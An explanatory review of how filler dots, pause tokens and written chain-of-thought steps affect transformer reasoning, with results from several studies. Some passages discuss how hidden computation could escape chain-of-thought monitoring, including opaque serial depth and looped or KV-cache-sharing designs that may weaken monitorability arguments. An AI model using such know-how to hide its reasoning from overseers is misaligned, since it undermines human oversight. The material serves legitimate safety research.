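# Extra tokens as scratch space in transformers, and what they show about chain-of-thought prompting

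## How a transformer computes, and why an extra token might help

Large language models produce text one small piece at a time. Nearly all of them are transformers, a kind of neural network that runs every piece of text through the same fixed stack of layers, whether the piece is easy or hard. A model that must answer at once therefore can't spend longer on a difficult question. Models tend to answer multi-step problems much better if they write out intermediate steps first. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought (CoT).

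The written steps seem to help partly because they contain useful results. A model that has written "17 × 6 = 102" can then use the 102. But each written token also sends the network through its layers once more, even if the token is gibberish. Researchers try to separate these two effects with filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem (dots, counting, lorem ipsum) and are placed between the question and the answer. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, count even a repetition of the question as filler, as long as the string takes minimal computation and a more demanding token follows it. Other researchers treat repetitions of the question as a separate condition.

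Commercial models from 2023 gained nothing from filler tokens, but Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*, found that counting to 300 before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems. Interpreting either result requires a rough understanding of what happens inside the network between the question and the answer.

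### From question to answer

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked two large open models, "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" (74 + 6 = 80). Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. DeepSeek V3, one of the two models, has a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens. Each token occupies one position in the sequence, and the model starts each position with a vector that depends only on the token there. In DeepSeek V3, this vector is a list of about 7,000 numbers.

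The vector then passes up through this model's roughly 60 layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so later layers can use that result unless a layer in between cancels it.

A layer has two parts. One of them, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. The other, attention, is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of many heads running side by side, and each head does roughly this:

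1. At every position it computes a query, a key and a value, all of them linear functions of the residual stream there.
2. At position *i* it compares the query with the key of each position *j* that it may use, and turns the scores into weights A(i,j) that sum to one.
3. It takes the weighted sum of the values, r(i) = Σ A(i,j) v(j), and adds a transformed version of that sum to the residual stream at position *i*.

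In a language model, attention at position *i* can use only that position and earlier ones, so *j* is never later than *i*. Attention also can't use the results of later layers. For example, layer 30 at one position uses what the earlier positions held after layer 29, but it can't use what they held after layer 50.

After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and software samples one token from that distribution. The software adds the new token to the end of the text, and the model processes it at its own position, starting from the first layer. Later tokens cannot change the keys and values at earlier positions, so the software stores these in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token.

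### What a dot can carry

An experimenter can put dots between the question and the answer. A dot's starting vector contains nothing about tungsten, but because the dot comes after the question, its attention heads can fetch information from the question's positions. Its MLPs can then process that information, and the results stay in the dot's residual stream. In later layers, the position that produces the answer can fetch those results through the dot's keys and values. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the same account in reply to a reader who wondered whether the model was writing a code into the filler. The model needs no code because the computation happens in the hidden vectors, while the filler text stays exactly as the experimenter typed it. Brauer and colleagues observed this kind of relay from question to filler to answer in the attention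 patterns of DeepSeek V3.

The answer position already has 7,000 numbers and 60 layers, but the dots may still help because those numbers have to carry the output of far more neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below therefore contain 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their output. Each added position provides another full-sized vector and another set of attention heads and neurons at each layer.

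A model may not learn to use this extra space. Ordinary training optimizes each position to predict the next token, which is easy after nine dots. Training also shapes early positions to help later ones, because the error signal flows back through attention, but this may not extend to rows of dots. The architecture allows filler to help, so if a particular model shows no gain, that may only mean it never learned to use the filler.

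Filler placed before the question cannot do any of this. Its positions come too early to attend to the question, so they compute the same thing whatever question follows. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler placed there. This result also gives some reason to doubt that odd text helps simply by making a model answer more carefully, since dots at the top of the prompt might then help as well.

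### One hundred extra positions in a 60-layer model

Suppose a model has 60 layers and receives 100 extra positions before it must answer. These positions hold either fixed dots or words that the model samples one by one. Either way, they add 100 × 60 = 6,000 layer computations, counting one layer at one position as one computation. The two cases differ in how many of those computations can happen in sequence.

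| | Nothing added | 100 fixed dots | 100 sampled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added layer computations | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Longest path from question to answer, in layers | 60 | 60 | 6,060 |
| Information returned from the top layer to the bottom | none | none | up to about 17 bits per word |

With dots, each step along a path from question to answer moves up one layer, either at the same position or to a later one. The model has only 60 layers, so it can't do a calculation that needs 61 layers in a row, however many dots the path passes through. Dots let the model do more computations side by side at the same depth (parallel width), but they don't extend the longest chain of computations in which each needs the result of the one before (serial depth).

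Sampling removes the limit that the number of layers sets on sequential computation. In a 60-layer model, the last position of the question passes through all 60 layers to produce a word. That word then enters the first layer at the next position and passes through all 60 again. If the model writes 100 words before the answer, it makes 101 passes, for a total of 60 × 101 = 6,060 layer steps in sequence. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base much of their case for monitoring written reasoning on the fact that, in a standard transformer, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the chain of thought.

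A generated token carries little information from the top layers back to the bottom. Picking one token out of 129,000 conveys at most log₂ 129,000 bits, or about 17, which is enough for an intermediate result like "74". By comparison, a vector of 7,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 112,000 bits. The upper layers at the new position can still read the upper layers at earlier positions through the KV cache, but only the chosen token carries any of that work to the bottom layers.

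The figure of 6,060 is also an upper limit that real text will rarely approach, because many words in a chain of thought are predictable and so convey almost no information. Dots are the extreme case. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes explicit reasoning as drawing steps y from π(· | x), where π is the model and x is the question, and then drawing an answer a from π(· | x, y). With a fixed row of dots, y is the same string for every x. Letting the model write the dots itself changes little, because a token that was certain to be a dot conveys zero bits.

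### How firm the ceiling is

Layers are a crude unit of depth because each one contains many small operations in sequence. Adding up *n* numbers two at a time, for example, takes log₂ *n* rounds. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, therefore count elementary operations. They define opaque serial depth as the longest path between two points that a person could read, such as written tokens. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, their upper bound is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Filler adds a trivial amount of depth because attention has more terms to sum. Adding 100 dots after a 1,000-token prompt raises the bound by fewer than three steps in more than 11,000.

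Other architectures can exceed this limit on serial depth. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that depth closely tracks layer count across open-weight models, with some exceptions, and describes designs for which it would not. A looped transformer runs its layers several times before each token, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops. COCONUT, an experimental method from Meta, feeds the whole final vector back into the first layer in place of a sampled token, so 1,000 steps give 1,000 times the depth of one pass.

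Filler experiments are harder to interpret when a model is looped and its different loops share the KV cache. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) shows that an early loop at one position could then read what a late loop stored at the previous position. Depth would therefore grow with the length of the text, even if the text were only dots. Press reports have suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is looped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has stated that the depth of its computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but MBaert objects that it is unclear whether he meant depth per token or over a whole output. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that dots add only width in Astra.

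### Four explanations of a gain

When added tokens raise accuracy, at least four things could be responsible, and they can easily be at work together.

The gain from chain-of-thought prompting could come from the content of the written steps. The words record intermediate results, which every later position can use from its first layers onward. If so, replacing the words with dots or with wrong steps should eliminate the gain.

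Extra tokens could help by adding serial depth through feedback. Each sampled token re-enters at the bottom layer, so the model can carry out more steps in a row than it has layers. This effect is hard to separate from that of the tokens' content, because extra depth is of little use unless the returned token carries useful information. The model can get this feedback from tokens that people can't read, though. Sheffield and colleagues discuss abstract CoT, which trains a model to reason in new tokens that have no meaning in any human language.

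Parallel width needs neither content nor feedback. It should help most when a problem splits into many small, independent pieces, such as looking up two atomic numbers, and least when each step depends on the result of the previous one. In a standard transformer, fixed dots add width without content or feedback, which is why so many of the experiments use them.

The remaining possible explanation is a cue effect, in which the added text may change how the model treats the prompt, regardless of the extra room it provides for computation. This effect can be large and harmful. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that filler made of animal or fruit names cut a Qwen3 model's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to near zero, while a list of Fibonacci numbers did no harm. Differences in the room available are unlikely to explain such a drop. A small gain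 from one kind of filler is therefore weak evidence of hidden computation until someone has varied the filler, its length and its place in the prompt.

### Two readings of one claim

People often say that the extra computation behind chain-of-thought gains comes mainly from visible reasoning tokens. This claim can mean two different things.

Extra tokens might improve answers because the model does more multiplications and additions to process them. If so, 100 dots should help about as much as 100 words, since both add 6,000 layer computations. A model that gains from its chain of thought but not from dots would be strong evidence against this explanation.

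It can also mean that the tokens supply both depth and content, by letting the model take more steps in sequence and recording the results of those steps. On this reading, we would expect dots to fail. A modest success for dots would also fit, because it would show only that extra width helps on some problems. The evidence against this reading would be a model that solved long, strictly sequential problems using filler tokens, with no informative token passing back to the first layer.

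The difference matters for supervising a model by reading its reasoning. If extra tokens help only by adding operations, the text could be about anything while the model works out the answer in its internal activations. If long reasoning requires feeding sampled tokens back into the model, the intermediate results have to pass through those tokens, which carry at most 17 bits each, though the architecture doesn't force the model to write them in plain English.

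## Written steps help and dots do not: experiments from 2021 to 2023

In 2021 and 2022, two research teams based largely at Google found that language models solve far more multi-step problems when they write out the steps first. A written step supplies content, feedback and extra width at once, so researchers tried replacing the steps with dots, counting or the alphabet, which keeps the added positions and removes nearly everything else. With one exception, the gain vanished. Greenblatt and Brauer and colleagues later found that several large models released since 2024 do use such filler, so the results below describe an earlier generation of models.

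### Scratchpads for arithmetic and code

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, argued that language models do badly at long addition partly because they must finish it in one pass through a fixed number of layers. They let the model write any number of intermediate tokens before its answer and called this space a scratchpad. They then fine-tuned models (trained them further) on examples in which the scratchpad followed the method that children learn at school. To add 29 and 57, the model writes the lines on the left, with spaces so that each digit is a separate token:

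| Scratchpad line | What it records |
|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | The problem, with nothing to carry yet |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | 9 + 7 = 16, so the last digit is 6 and the carry is 1 |
| , 8 6 C: 0 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, with nothing to carry |
| 0 8 6 | The finished sum |

The answer, 86, follows. No line requires more than adding two digits and a carry. Nye and colleagues expected the scratchpad to help partly by giving the model more time on harder problems and by letting it refer back to written intermediate results instead of holding everything in its activations. They also expected small errors to be less likely to build up from line to line, because sampling turns a slightly wrong internal state into a definite digit.

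The researchers fine-tuned models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 100,000 addition problems with numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad could solve these problems, but even the largest model without one could not. On numbers with nine or ten digits, longer than any in the training data, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved as their size increased.

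Nye and colleagues also had models evaluate polynomials and predict the output of Python programs. For a polynomial, the scratchpad gave the value of each term. For a program, it gave a trace, which lists each line of code as it runs and the value of every variable after that line. In the table, "few-shot" means the model saw three or four solved examples in its prompt and had no further training.

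| Task | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, few-shot, 137 billion parameters | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials, fine-tuned, 8 billion parameters | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Simple synthetic programs, few-shot | 11% | 26.5% |
| Simple synthetic programs, fine-tuned | 20% | 41.5% |
| Human-written programs, fine-tuned on 374 tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| Human-written programs, fine-tuned with 17,000 more programs | 5.1% | 17.3% |

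The 26.5% depends on a lenient marking rule. The model kept giving the final value the wrong variable name, and it would have scored roughly zero under the original rule.

When the model had only 374 tasks of human-written programs to learn from, it solved fewer tasks with a scratchpad than without one. Solving a task meant getting all three of its test inputs right. On single inputs, the scratchpad was slightly ahead, at 24.6% against 22.0%. The model traced just 0.9% of the tasks perfectly, so a long scratchpad full of mistakes helped about as little as no scratchpad. With extra programs in the training data, it traced 13.1% of tasks perfectly and gave more correct answers. This suggests that accurate steps mattered more than the number of tokens, although a model that has learned to trace programs well may also be better at predicting their output in other ways.

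The scratchpad models had also received more information during training, because every example included the intermediate steps. To check whether this explained the gain, Nye and colleagues trained a model on addition with scratchpads and then trained it again to answer directly. The earlier scratchpad training brought no significant benefit. Apparently, training on the steps helped only if the model also wrote them out when answering.

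These experiments compared a full scratchpad with no scratchpad, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from the recorded digits and how much from the extra passes through the network.

### Chain-of-thought prompting and its controls

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without any training. An ordinary few-shot prompt contains some solved problems followed by a new one, and the model continues the pattern. Wei and colleagues added reasoning to the solved problems. In one of them, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first shows that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. After eight such examples, a large model writes out reasoning for the new problem too.

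Wei and colleagues' best-known result is on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that was trained on the task and used a second model to check its solutions. The largest GPT-3 model they tried with chain-of-thought prompting went from 15.6% to 46.9%.

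Small models mostly got worse with chain-of-thought prompting. The accuracy of a GPT-3 model with about 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4%, and Wei and colleagues noticed that small models wrote fluent chains of thought that made no sense. These models gained nothing from the extra tokens and the extra passes through their layers. The benefit also depended on the problem. PaLM scored 94.1% on single-operation problems with or without a chain of thought, but its score on a set of multi-step problems rose from 42.2% to 94.7%.

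Wei and colleagues tried three other prompts to find out which part of the chain of thought helped. They give exact figures mainly for LaMDA, an earlier Google model with 137 billion parameters, because further runs on larger models were expensive. SVAMP and MAWPS are sets of word problems that mostly need fewer steps than GSM8K. In the last-letters task, the model joins the last letters of two words, so "Lady Gaga" gives "ya". In the coin task, two people each flip a coin or leave it alone, and the task is to determine whether it is still heads up, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

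| LaMDA 137B, % correct | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS | Last letters | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 6.5 | 29.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Chain of thought | 14.3 | 36.7 | 57.9 | 77.5 | 99.6 |
| Equation only | 5.4 | 35.1 | 50.1 | – | – |
| Dots | 6.4 | 28.0 | 41.3 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Reasoning after the answer | 6.1 | 30.7 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 50.2 |

With the equation-only prompt, the model writes a formula and then the answer. If a chain of thought helped only by producing the formula, this prompt should do just as well. It nearly did on SVAMP but gave no gain on GSM8K, whose questions Wei and colleagues think are too complicated to turn into a formula in one step. In their example, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6. This formula takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points, but it happens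 to equal 9, the correct total. LaMDA therefore made an arithmetic error too, so the example doesn't isolate the difficulty of turning a question into a formula.

The dots prompt tests whether the model simply needs more computation for longer problems. The model writes one dot for every character in the equation that would solve the problem, then answers. On all the tasks in the table, LaMDA scored about the same as when it answered directly. Wei and colleagues concluded that variable computation alone does not explain the success of chain-of-thought prompting. In their robot-planning task with PaLM, dots lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 74.2%.

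This control gave the model fewer extra tokens than a chain of thought does. For the tennis-ball problem, an equation such as 5 + 2 * 3 = 11 has 14 characters, so the dots are at most 14 tokens, and fewer if the tokenizer groups several dots together. The written reasoning is about 25 tokens. A defender of the extra-computation view could argue that the dots failed because there were too few of them.

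The equation-only prompt helps answer this because Wei and colleagues matched the number of dots to the number of characters in the equation. On SVAMP, LaMDA scored 35.1% after writing an equation and 28.0% after writing about as many dots. On MAWPS the scores were 50.1% and 41.3%. The two strings probably differ somewhat in tokens. Still, LaMDA gained from short strings that contained information about the problem and lost a little from dots.

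In another comparison, one author rewrote the example solutions more tersely while keeping their content. LaMDA's accuracy fell from 14.3% to 11.1% on GSM8K but rose from 57.9% to 59.6% on MAWPS and from 36.7% to 38.7% on SVAMP. If accuracy depended on the number of tokens, the shorter solutions should have lowered it on all three benchmarks.

In the remaining control, Wei and colleagues tested whether chain-of-thought examples help only by activating relevant knowledge, a cue effect. They moved the reasoning in the example solutions to after the answer, so LaMDA could still read all of it but had to answer before writing any reasoning of its own. LaMDA's accuracy barely improved, so reading worked solutions wasn't enough.

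The reasoning that the model writes could also act as a cue. Careful-sounding text might lead the model to continue as a careful author would, and so to give a better answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) mentions this hypothesis and cites Wei and colleagues as evidence against it. But with Wei and colleagues' reversed prompt, the model writes its reasoning after the answer, too late to affect it, so the result is evidence only against a cue from the examples.

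Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's chains that led to correct answers on GSM8K word problems, and the reasoning was sound in all but one or two. Of 50 chains with wrong answers, 46% were right apart from a small error such as a miscalculation or a missing step. We would expect correct answers to come with sound steps if the model was using the steps, but also if the same ability produced both.

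### Dots as long as the whole chain

Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reaches its answer. If dots produced the same gain as written reasoning, the model might be doing useful computation that did not appear in its text.

The study used a model with 175 billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which favours answers people rate highly. It tested the model on eight multiple-choice tasks. Three covered school science, including an easier and a harder version of one test. The other five covered algebra word problems (AQuA), logic questions from the Chinese civil service exam (LogiQA), general exam questions, text completion, and questions that invite common misconceptions.

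For every question they sampled 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences. They then replaced the chain with "..." tokens, each a space and three full stops. The number of these tokens ranged from zero to the token length of the longest of the 100 chains, in steps of five. This dealt with the main weakness of the earlier dots control, since the model now had at least as many extra positions as any of its own chains would have given it.

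Accuracy did not rise with any number of dots. On two of the tasks it fell slightly as more dots were added, and Lanham and colleagues suggest this was because the model had rarely seen such text in training.

Written reasoning hadn't helped much on most of these tasks either:

| Task | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% |
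| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 96% | 96% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% |

Reasoning barely improved scores on ARC Easy or LogiQA, so there was almost no gain for the dots to reproduce. The informative case is AQuA, where reasoning added 15 points and dots added nothing.

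When Lanham and colleagues cut the chains short, they found that the reasoning changed the model's final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on the three school-science sets. Inserting a mistake into one sentence and letting the model carry on gave almost the same ranking of tasks. So dots failed to help even on AQuA, where the model relied most on its written reasoning. To test whether the model's phrasing contained hidden useful information, Lanham and colleagues had a second model reword the chains without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all the tasks.

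The comparison with zero dots has a small flaw. After the reasoning or its replacement, the prompt asked for the single most likely answer and supplied the opening words of the reply. Even with zero dots, this put roughly 20 tokens with no information about the problem between the question and the answer. If a model got most of the benefit of extra tokens from the first few dozen, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in Greenblatt's later tests, some of that benefit would already be in the baseline. This makes the experiment less sensitive to small effects, but it can't explain the 15 points the model gained on AQuA from reasoning under the same prompt.

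### Counting, the alphabet and one exception

After hearing of Lanham's results, Sachan (2023) investigated at Redwood Research whether filler tokens help LLMs, and reported the work in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*. He considered four kinds of filler: counting to *n*, reciting the first *n* letters of the alphabet, repeating " …" *n* times, and polite openings such as "Certainly, I can assist you with that". The dots and polite openings did poorly in early trials, so he continued with counting and the alphabet.

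Each prompt contained three solved examples with filler between question and answer, and the model then had to write its own filler before answering. For example, it might have to count to 10 and then give the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Such predictable tokens feed almost no information back to the model.

Sachan tested GPT-4 on GSM8K, predicting the next term of a quadratic sequence, adding 10 to 15 small numbers, and finding greatest common divisors. He ran GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 on some of these tasks. Neither benefited from the filler, and both often made mistakes in it, such as skipping a number when counting to 20. He also ran the GPT-3 family on 13 tasks from Big Bench Hard, a collection of problems that often need several steps of reasoning. There he measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which should reveal smaller changes than counting right answers.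 GPT-3 showed no benefit at any size.

Sachan chose a wide range of tasks because he didn't know in advance which would benefit most, and he gave greatest common divisors as an example of one that extra width could help with. People normally use Euclid's algorithm, in which each division needs the remainder from the last. A model with many spare positions could work differently:

1. An early layer assigns each filler position a different candidate divisor.
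2. A middle layer checks, at all the positions at once, whether the candidate divides both numbers.
3. A later layer collects the results and returns the largest candidate that passed.

Counting would also supply the candidates, since the model could test 7 at the position that holds "7". GPT-4's results on this task were noisy, with no clear trend. Its results on quadratic sequences were flat, and Sachan saw at most a weak improvement on addition.

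On GSM8K, however, GPT-4 gained about 10 percentage points. The gain was highly statistically significant, and Sachan saw a similar one when he changed the prompt slightly. This surprised him, and he could not say what was special about GSM8K, which consists mostly of problems that need sequential steps.

One reader of Sachan's post thought that GPT-4 might be just large enough to have learned to use filler during its ordinary training. Another objected that Claude 2 was nearly as capable as GPT-4 and showed no such effect. That reader suspected that the strange text acted as a cue, which might push GPT-4 out of habits that it had acquired in RLHF and that hurt its arithmetic. Or, if GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through only some of its parts (the "experts"), odd input might reach better experts than a plain question would. The same reader pointed out that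 GPT-4 had trained on GSM8K problems. Sachan doubted both cue explanations. GPT-3.5 had also gone through RLHF, and he would have been surprised if training had left GPT-4 sending ordinary maths problems to the wrong experts so often that fixing it added 10 points.

Greenblatt later tried GPT-4 on two other sets of maths problems. On easy competition problems, its accuracy was 16.6% without filler and 16.9% with it. On generated arithmetic, it was 10.5% without filler and 10.3% with it. Both differences are well within chance. These tests don't show that the original gain was a mistake, because Greenblatt did not rerun GSM8K and he put the filler in the prompt, whereas Sachan had GPT-4 write it. But if GPT-4 had a general ability to compute over filler, it should have improved on at least one of the other problem sets, so it seems more likely that the gain came from something particular to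 GSM8K or to Sachan's prompts for it.

### What a null result with filler can show

LaMDA, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Anthropic's 175-billion-parameter model did not benefit from filler on the tasks in these experiments. We can extend this result to transformers in general only if we assume that a model will use extra positions whenever they would help.

One of Sachan's readers argued that filler could never help, since a fixed string can't store intermediate results. Another replied that the residual stream at the filler positions can store them. The first reader then accepted that filler could add computation, but doubted that this explained GPT-4's gain on one of four tasks.

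*Let's Think Dot by Dot* lists other possible explanations for the failures. Transformers might be unable to express the right computation, or able to express it but unlikely to learn it in training. The models might have been too small. Or the researchers might have chosen tasks on which filler helps little.

Sachan favoured the last of these for part of his results. He came to think that Big Bench Hard had probably been a poor choice, because its tasks consist of steps that must happen in order, and extra width does little for those. Much of GSM8K and AQuA also consists of such steps.

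But it doesn't explain all the failures. Finding a greatest common divisor has a parallel solution, and so does the last-letters task, since the last letter of "Lady" doesn't depend on the last letter of "Gaga". LaMDA got 7.2% on last letters with dots and 5.8% without, a difference no larger than reordering the examples produced. The coin task involves only two possible flips, and a model with dozens of layers has plenty of depth and width for that. Yet LaMDA's accuracy was no better than chance until it wrote out its reasoning, and then it was almost always right. LaMDA probably had enough room to compute, but it seems not to have learned to carry out the procedure silently, and the worked examples showed how to do it in writing.

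That suggests the reason was a lack of training. None of these models had been trained on filler tokens, so they could have failed to use the dots even with enough scratch space and a suitable problem.

The same consideration weakens the narrower conclusion that hidden computation plays no part in chain-of-thought gains. A model might do useful hidden computation at the positions of the words it writes, because its training was full of text where such computation helped, but do none at a row of dots, which rarely appeared between a question and an answer in its training. Replacing the words with dots would then remove the hidden computation too, and the results would look just like those of Wei and of Lanham. Filler that reads like natural text would be a better test. Sachan tried this with polite openings but stopped after a few trials, and thought they deserved a proper investigation.

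The experiments were also better at ruling out large effects than small ones. A gain as large as the one from chain of thought, which more than doubled LaMDA's score on GSM8K, would have been hard to miss. Counting to 300 later gave Opus 4.5 a gain of about 13% relative to where it started. The same relative improvement would have raised LaMDA's score from 6.5% to about 7.3%, which could easily have gone unnoticed because the score varied by about 0.4 of a point with the order of the examples.

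There is good evidence, then, that these models could not have got their chain-of-thought gains from blank positions. This counts against the simplest version of the extra-computation view, in which any 100 tokens are about as useful as any other 100. We can't tell from it whether the written steps helped by recording results or by letting the model take more steps in sequence, because dots remove both. We also can't tell what a model could do with dots if it had learned to use them. Sachan proposed testing this by fine-tuning Llama 2 or GPT-4 on filler. He also knew of a toy transformer, trained by Oam Patel to find greatest common divisors, that did much better with filler, but he wasn't sure the result would replicate. A year later, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* reported that transformers can learn to use dots if they are trained on a suitable task.

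## Pause tokens and memory tokens: training a model to use blank positions

LaMDA and the other models that failed to use dots had never trained on them. In *Think before you speak* (2023), Goyal, Ji and colleagues trained language models from scratch with a blank "pause" token, then placed several pauses between the question and the answer. Their larger model's score rose from 36% to 56% on a reading-comprehension test, but only from 7.5% to 8.5% on grade-school maths problems. Other researchers have since found better ways to train with pauses, and one group now argues that pauses help mainly by changing what a model learns, whether or not it uses the extra positions when it answers.

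### Memory tokens and registers

Blank tokens are older than chain-of-thought prompting. *Memory Transformer* (Burtsev, Kuratov and colleagues, 2020) added a few extra tokens before the input, each with a learned starting vector, and the model processed them like any others. Because these positions didn't have to represent words of their own, they could store information about the whole text. According to Goyal and colleagues, the gains were minimal. The models were small, with at most 277 million parameters, and were trained with memory tokens only on the target task.

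In a language model, memory tokens at the start of the input can't attend to the text after them, just as filler tokens before a question can't attend to the question. *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (2022) points out that moving the memory tokens to the end prevents the text from attending to them. That doesn't matter when only the answer needs to use the extra tokens, so pause tokens usually go after the question.

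Image models turned out to make their own memory tokens. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed that a few patches ended up with much larger vectors than the rest. These patches looked almost the same as their neighbours, so the model lost little by overwriting them. Simple classifiers did badly at recovering a patch's position or appearance from these vectors, which instead held information about the whole picture. When the researchers added blank tokens, called registers, the model used those for storage and stopped overwriting the patches.

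A transformer can therefore learn to compute in spare positions without a training task designed for that purpose. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the large vectors to a small set of neurons, and found that adding registers to an already trained model worked about as well as training with them. That model had already learned to use spare positions because its training images contained many of them. Ordinary text may have fewer positions that a model can overwrite without losing information it needs.

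### How Goyal and colleagues trained with pauses

Language models usually learn to predict the next token across a huge collection of text (pretraining), then learn a particular task (finetuning). Goyal and colleagues pretrained their models on 200 billion tokens of web text. For the pause models, they inserted pause tokens at random positions in each 2,048-token sequence, adding 10% to its length, then trimmed it back to 2,048 tokens.

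Suppose the text is "the cat sat" and two pauses fall after "cat". The training loss is

L = Σ −log p(token k+1 | tokens 1 to k), summed over every k whose next token is not a pause.

At "cat" and at the first pause, the next token is a pause, so the model's output there doesn't count toward the loss. At the second pause, the model has to predict "sat". The model never learns to produce pauses, but the error on "sat" flows back through attention into both pauses, so training can shape what the model computes at those positions.

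In finetuning, the researchers added either 10 or 50 pause tokens after the question, ignored every output before the last pause, and trained the model on the answer. At test time, they added pauses and ignored outputs in the same way. The output at a pause is never fed back into the first layer, so pauses add only parallel computation.

They tried all four combinations of pauses and no pauses at the two stages, on models with about 1.3 billion and 136 million parameters. These are the larger model's scores, averaged over five finetuning runs. Where there are two numbers, the first is for 10 pauses and the second for 50.

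| Task | No pauses | Pretraining only | Finetuning only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions on a passage) | 36.4 | 38.4 | 36.6 / 40.2 | 51.7 / 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA | 26.9 | 27.7 | 28.8 / 28.7 | 34.8 / 32.3 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.4 | 13.7 | 18.4 / 18.5 | 18.8 / 18.5 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 / 23.9 | 24.9 / 26.9 |
| Web Questions (facts) | 13.7 | 15.0 | 9.0 / 12.4 | 13.8 / 16.0 |
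| CoQA (questions on a passage) | 29.9 | 31.1 | 30.7 / 30.3 | 31.3 / 31.6 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 7.5 | 7.7 | 6.9 / 6.5 | 8.5 / 7.7 |
| PhysicalIQA | 73.3 | 74.1 | 73.9 / 74.0 | 74.1 / 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 / 37.8 | 37.7 / 37.8 |

With pauses at both stages, the model beat the standard one on eight of the nine tasks, but only the gains on SQuAD and CommonSenseQA are large. The one-point gain on GSM8K is about the size of the variation between runs. Goyal and colleagues also report the better result from 10 or 50 pauses for each task, which slightly inflates the pause models' scores.

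The researchers suggest that extra positions help with reading comprehension because each one can attend to a different part of the passage. The gain would then come from parallel width. This explanation fits SQuAD better than CommonSenseQA, which has no passage. The smaller model also gained on CommonSenseQA, but not on SQuAD. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a small model to need the extra positions more. They conjecture that it had too few parameters to do many different computations at once.

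### Why pauses at finetuning alone did little

When pauses were first introduced in finetuning, the model improved slightly on about five tasks and did worse on GSM8K and Web Questions. A model pretrained with pauses scored about 15 points higher on SQuAD with the same number of extra positions at test time, so having the extra positions is clearly not enough.

Goyal and colleagues think that standard pretraining strongly biases a model toward answering quickly, and that a short finetuning run can't undo this. Their model saw about 20 billion pauses in pretraining, but only about 3 million in finetuning on GSM8K with 10 pauses per question. The researchers also put 10 or 50 full stops before a standard model's answers, without training it to use them, and found no gain, as Lanham and colleagues had with dots.

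This supports the suspicion that the early filler experiments failed for lack of training. But it doesn't show that pretraining has to include blank positions. The finetuning runs may have been too short, and a later experiment at Google DeepMind suggests they were.

### Do the extra parameters or the changed data explain the gain?

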